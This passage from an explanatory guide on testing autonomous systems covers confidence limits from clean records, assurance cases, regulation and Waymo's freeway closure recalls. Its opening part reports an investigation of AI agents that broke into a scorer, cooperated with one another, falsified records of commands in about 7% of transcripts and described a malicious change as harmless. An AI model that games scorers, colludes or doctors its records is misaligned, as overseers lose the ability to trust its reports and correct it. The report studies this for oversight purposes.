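The evidence that agents wanted to help each other is more ambiguous. Some took part in experiments that were likely to ruin their own task, so that others could learn from the result. But several of them believed they could no longer pass, so they had little to lose. A clearer test would use agents that still expected to pass.

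### How far to trust the records

The agents had a reason to tamper with the evidence, since they expected a scorer to read it. In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, an agent falsified the record of a command or its result. The cases the investigators found were small, obvious trials. They looked for subtler ones and found none, but can't rule them out. The agents don't seem to have altered their chains of thought, perhaps because they didn't expect the scorer to read them.

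The investigators began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They later had about 285, but these covered only about 30% of the activity related to the attack, so they asked for more. To check the final set, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had sent each one. They found the exact action behind 93 and the probable sender of another six. They discovered the false commands only with this final set, which suggests that a selection of transcripts can mislead even if every transcript in it is genuine.

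Because there was so much text, the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it. The model made mistakes, some of which they noticed only much later. It tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it did not make clear that an agent had given a malicious change a harmless description. About 5% of the agents in the incident were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the investigators acknowledge that they might not have noticed if the model had lied to them.

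The investigators were also working at OpenAI's invitation, and OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The two sides agreed on seven questions, six of them close to ones METR had already published and one added at OpenAI's request. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. They also say that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their judgements while drafting the report and handling the redactions.

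The agreed scope excluded several questions, including how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that training had taught the agents to work together in some situations, which might explain their cooperation, but the investigators could not pursue this. The Decoder reports that METR wants full investigations to trace such behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's remedies address the cause. These investigations could take weeks or months.

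Testers would need an experiment, not just records, to separate the two main motives. They could rebuild the situation in a sealed simulation and give half the agents the scorer's complete source code at the start. Agents that wanted to understand the scorer would have much less reason to break in anywhere, while agents that wanted solutions would have as much reason as before. But about 95% of the agents in the incident came from an internal research model that OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted, and neither the investigators nor OpenAI's researchers could run it. They could try the experiment on GPT-5.6 Sol, although its motives may have been different.

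## Judging whether the evidence is enough to let the system operate

Testers usually haven't explained everything a system does by the time a company or regulator has to decide whether it may operate. The evidence often includes a clean test record, such as 1,000 trips without a failure, and it is easy to conclude too much from one.

### What a clean record supports

If a system's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)^n. Testers get the 3/*n* limit mentioned earlier by asking how high *p* could be if a clean record still had a 5% chance:

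(1 − *p*)^n = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/*n*

If a system completes 1,000 test runs without failing, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 0.3%. A system that fails on average once in 400 runs would still complete all 1,000 without failing about 8% of the time. A single failure in the 1,000 runs raises the limit to 0.47%.

The limit applies only to situations drawn in the same way as the tests. Suppose 10% of a taxi's trips will be in rain, but all 1,000 tests took place in dry weather. The taxi could fail on every wet trip, and so on 10% of its real trips, without the tests revealing it. Runs from a search program or a pairwise design give no such limit either, because they are not random samples.

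The runs must also be independent. If testers drive 50 times down each of 20 streets, and the car always does the same thing on a given street, they have 20 results instead of 1,000, and the limit rises to 14%. The true limit is between 0.3% and 14%. Testers can't narrow this range from the record alone, because without any failures they can't see whether failures cluster on particular streets.

### How far commercial mileage helps

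In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied the same formula to road deaths. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have needed to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would have taken about 12.5 years, so test driving alone could not provide enough evidence.

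Commercial fleets now cover such distances much faster. In June 2026 Waymo put its total at more than 170 million miles, according to TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. Even if nobody had died in those miles, the upper limit on the death rate would be 1.8 per 100 million miles, still above the human rate RAND used.

Severe crashes are rarer than less severe ones, so conclusions about them are less firm. Waymo claims a thirteenfold reduction in crashes that cause serious injury or worse. Suppose human drivers would have had 39 such crashes over the same miles and Waymo's cars had 3 (invented numbers that match the claimed ratio). The true reduction could then plausibly be anywhere from fourfold to 63-fold. That would be good evidence of an improvement if the human figure came from comparable roads, but the size of the improvement would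 be very uncertain.

The number of crashes can also rise while the crash rate falls. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in the city tripled in a year as the fleet grew, although the company's crash rate per mile is falling.

As with the school-bus fault, the total may be weak evidence about new software or faults that cause no collisions. It is also weak evidence about freeways. Waymo began offering freeway rides only in November 2025, so most of the miles were probably on city streets.

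### Estimating what nobody has seen

Testers can estimate how often new kinds of situation will turn up by counting the kinds they have seen exactly once. The statistician I. J. Good published this method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. Suppose testers sort 2,000 trips by the most unusual thing that happened on each, such as a flooded lane or an officer directing traffic, and 12 kinds appear exactly once. The estimated chance that the next trip will include a new kind is 12/2,000, or 0.6%.

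Of the 2,000 trips in the record, 12 were each the only trip of their kind, so each of those 12 would have been new to someone who had seen the other 1,999.

A service with 10,000 trips a day would then have about 60 a day of kinds that never occurred in the tests. The car may handle many of them well, as the method estimates how often new kinds appear, not how often the car fails. If 8 other kinds appeared exactly twice in the tests, the estimate's standard error is about √(12 + 2 × 8)/2,000, or 0.26 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be from 0.1% to 1.1%.

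The method assumes that the trips are independent and that future trips will come from the same mixture as the tested ones. A storm can break the first assumption. If five trips run into flooding on the same day, flooding no longer counts as rare, even though the testers have seen only one storm. Counting days instead of trips would reduce this problem. A new city or the first winter breaks the second assumption.

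The estimate also depends on how finely the testers sort the trips. If they count each depth of water as a separate kind of trip, more kinds will appear only once and the estimate will rise. They should therefore fix the categories before looking at the results, and base them on differences likely to affect the car's behaviour.

### One design in thousands of cars

An average failure rate does not show whether failures will come one at a time or all together. Suppose each of 1,000 cars fails on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, about one car fails per day, and ten or more will fail on the same day less than once in 20,000 years. If all the failures have a shared cause, the average is the same, but no car fails on 999 days in 1,000 and every car fails on the remaining day, which could block a city's streets.

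Cars with identical software are closer to the second case whenever they meet the same scene. Waymo's filing with NHTSA about freeway construction zones lists 13 times when its cars entered closed areas between 11 April and 18 May 2026, and all 13 fell on just three days. Thirteen independent events over those 38 days would typically fall on about 11 days. The expected number is somewhat lower here because Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the period. On 18 May, seven cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area.

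Shared software also has an advantage over human drivers, since one good repair can quickly fix every car. A bad release spreads just as quickly, so developers can install new software on a few dozen cars first. They can also limit how many cars enter one area until they know how the new version behaves there.

### Assurance cases and licensing by task

Failure rates, decision records and monitor tests support different conclusions, and someone has to combine them. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Road-safety rules usually call it a safety case. For a taxi limited to mapped city streets and moderate rain, the main parts might be:

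| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| It rarely fails within its limits | Trips drawn at random from a model of the domain | Roads or weather missing from the model |
| It acts for the right reasons | Decision records and experiments that separate explanations | Two errors that cancel out |
| It recognises conditions it can't handle | Detection rate at a realistic false-alarm rate | A condition that impairs the car and its monitor alike |
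| It then reaches a safe state | Fault injection in one car and across a fleet | Many cars needing help at once |
| It stays within its limits | Maps, weather data and permission settings | A flood or closure that nobody has reported |

The claims depend on one another. Suppose the taxi meets conditions beyond its limits on 1 trip in 1,000 and, without its monitor, would fail in half of them. If the monitor prevents 90% of those failures, 1 trip in 20,000 ends in failure (0.001 × 0.5 × 0.1). But if the developers measured the 90% in different conditions, and the monitor prevents only 40% of failures in the conditions the taxi meets, about 1 trip in 3,300 ends in failure. A reviewer of the assurance case should check which conditions the developers measured the 90% in.

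The main danger of an assurance case is that the people writing it start from the conclusion they want. In 2006, a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found in his official review three years later that the aircraft's safety case had missed the hazards that caused the fire, partly because those involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway. Independent reviewers can help, especially if their job is to look for entries for the table's last column.

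Another option is to license the system by task, starting with a narrow one and widening its permission as evidence accumulates, much as a pilot qualifies on one type of aircraft at a time. For example, once staff have approved 300 consecutive drafts from the refund agent without corrections, which puts its error rate below about 1%, the shop could let it pay refunds of up to $20 on its own, and later raise the limit to $200.

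Licensing a system in stages limits the harm a mistaken judgement can do, but evidence from one stage may not carry over to the next. Years of driving on city streets did not show that Waymo's cars could handle a closed freeway lane, and an agent that is careful while staff check its work may be less careful when they stop. Each new permission therefore needs its own assurance case and conditions for revoking that permission.

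California combines the two approaches. Under rules the state adopted on 28 April 2026, a manufacturer must test first with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to operate commercially. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that each phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles or 500,000 for heavy ones, and that the manufacturer must also prepare a structured safety case. The DMV can restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or weather conditions when public safety requires it.

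Driving 50,000 miles without a crash would only show that the crash rate is probably below one in 17,000 miles. American drivers have a police-recorded crash roughly once every 500,000 miles. The mileage requirement therefore ensures some experience but can't demonstrate human-level safety, so the safety case has to supply most of the evidence.

### What other rules require

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. Developers must test the weapons realistically against opponents who adapt, and retest them after changes. A weapon that can't complete an engagement as its operators intended must end it or prompt them for further input. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before the military uses them.

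Military policy is changing. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that a presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered the secretary to update departmental policy. A month later, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) called for updated definitions of autonomous weapons. Developers should therefore check that the 2023 text still applies.

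UL 4600 is a voluntary standard for autonomous products that the American safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories first issued in 2020. It requires the developer to produce a safety case and have it independently assessed, and it lists hazards that the developer must address or justify leaving out. It doesn't set a pass mark or a required number of test miles. After release, the developer has to track indicators of whether the safety case's assumptions still hold.

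The United Nations has taken a similar approach to automated driving. Its vehicle-regulation forum adopted global rules on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers need a safety case and, as UN News (2026) reports, audited safety management systems. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) adds that they must test the vehicles in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitor them after release.

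The rules were issued as UN Regulation No. 185, for countries where an authority approves a vehicle before sale, and as a parallel Global Technical Regulation. The second also covers countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, but it doesn't take effect there until NHTSA adopts it. For now, federal oversight of American driverless cars relies heavily on crash reports, investigations and recalls, while states decide who may operate the cars.

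The draft global regulation from January 2026 required an automated system to perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. This standard is clear enough in some situations. For example, a careful driver would not steer between cones into a closed lane. The standard is less helpful for rare crashes, because someone still has to choose an acceptable crash rate and decide how much evidence is needed to show that a system meets it.

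### A remedy for closed freeway lanes

Waymo's attempts to keep its cars out of freeway construction zones show how hard it can be to judge a fix. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. The company restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. After those changes, on 18 May, its cars drove between cones into closed lanes seven times. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided on a recall on 8 June.

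In the filing, Waymo said the cars had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Testers can separate these causes. For example, if a car swerves around a slow lorry and passes between cones into a closed lane, testers could run the scene without the lorry, with the car's route leading through the closed lane. They could also replay the original scene with the closure entered correctly in the car's world model.

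| Explanation | No lorry | Closure entered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Does not recognise the closure | Enters | Stays out |
| Recognises it, but ranks the lorry as the greater danger | Stays out | Enters |
| Has both faults | Enters | Enters |
| Misses the closure only when the lorry hides the cones | Stays out | Stays out |

Waymo's June software update addressed both causes and made the car slow down when it might be in a construction zone. The company also improved its information about planned closures and made more remote help available. It began installing the software on 16 June and resumed some freeway driving nine days later. Making all the changes together was a reasonable way to protect road workers quickly, but if the cars improved, nobody outside the company could tell which change had helped.

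The entries resumed in the autumn. According to Rivers, Waymo's November filing, recall 26E086, lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In one case, on 5 November, three cars entered a construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that the next day a car tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway.

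California's Department of Motor Vehicles issued its freeway ban on 11 November, and Waymo then also suspended its freeway service in other states. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that, in the department's view, the new incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and corrective actions after the May incidents. Waymo filed the new recall on 19 November and was still working on a remedy, according to The Straits Times. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events.

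The totals before and after the June fix are similar, with 13 entries in 38 days in the spring and 11 in 40 days in the autumn. But as with the school-bus fix, outsiders can't judge whether it worked without knowing how many closures the cars met in each period. The apparent lull in between is just as hard to interpret, since it could reflect better software, better lists of planned closures or less freeway driving.

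The cars in Burlingame did much the same as those in May, so the remedy was at least incomplete. The Highway Patrol's traffic break is a different problem, because moving police cars had closed the road without cones or signs. A car that recognised every cone on the freeway could still make that mistake, much as KataGo learned to stop one ring attack and then lost to another.

Koopman had already criticised Waymo's approach in June, in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*. He pointed out that flooded roads, school buses and construction zones had each led to a quick fix, further incidents and then a recall. He argued that operating restrictions are hard to get right because a company can't track every hazard in real time. The autumn entries and NHTSA's query into the school-bus remedy support his doubts about how Waymo checks its fixes. He also observed that the recalls followed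 news coverage, but this is weaker evidence, as he acknowledges, and Waymo's safety committee began reviewing the Phoenix events the day after the second group.

### Retesting after a fix

The case suggests a procedure for testing any repair:

1. Reproduce the failure with the old software. If the old version passes the reconstructed scene, a pass by the new version means nothing.
2. Vary the scene. For a closed lane, testers could replace the cones with barrels, signs or police cars, change the light and the traffic, and keep some variants secret from the developers.
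3. Test each suspected cause separately. One version of the software could contain only the better recognition and another only the new priorities, to show what each contributes and whether the car needs both.
4. After every change, rerun the old cases, including those the system handled well. A car that has become warier of cones might brake hard for a few on the shoulder of an open freeway.
5. Keep the operating limits until the variants pass, then lift them in stages.

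The number of runs matters at each step. Suppose the old software enters the closed lane in 30% of runs and the new version does so in none of 10. If nothing had improved, there would be only about a 3% chance of this result, so the fix probably helped. But a failure rate of up to 26% is still plausible. Getting that upper limit below 1% takes 299 runs without a failure.

Even a 1% chance of entering a closed lane may be too high for a fleet. If its cars meet 100 closures a night, they would enter about one closed lane every night. To support a claim of no more than one entry a month, testers would need about 9,000 runs without an entry. Most of those runs would have to be in simulation, and testers would have to check the simulator against real closures.

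A fix can also pass by luck after repeated attempts. If a developer submits 20 ineffective versions of a fix and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Testers should therefore count the rejected versions and test the final version on new scenes.

When they lift the limits, they can start with a few cars on a few freeways and decide in advance what would stop the trial, such as a single entry into a closed lane. They also need to record every closure the cars encounter, because a month without an entry is weak evidence if the cars encountered only a dozen closures.

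California's restriction will stay until Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Waymo plans to keep testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, who can take over before a car enters a closed lane. Testers would need to replay each takeover in simulation to find out whether the car would have entered the closed lane.
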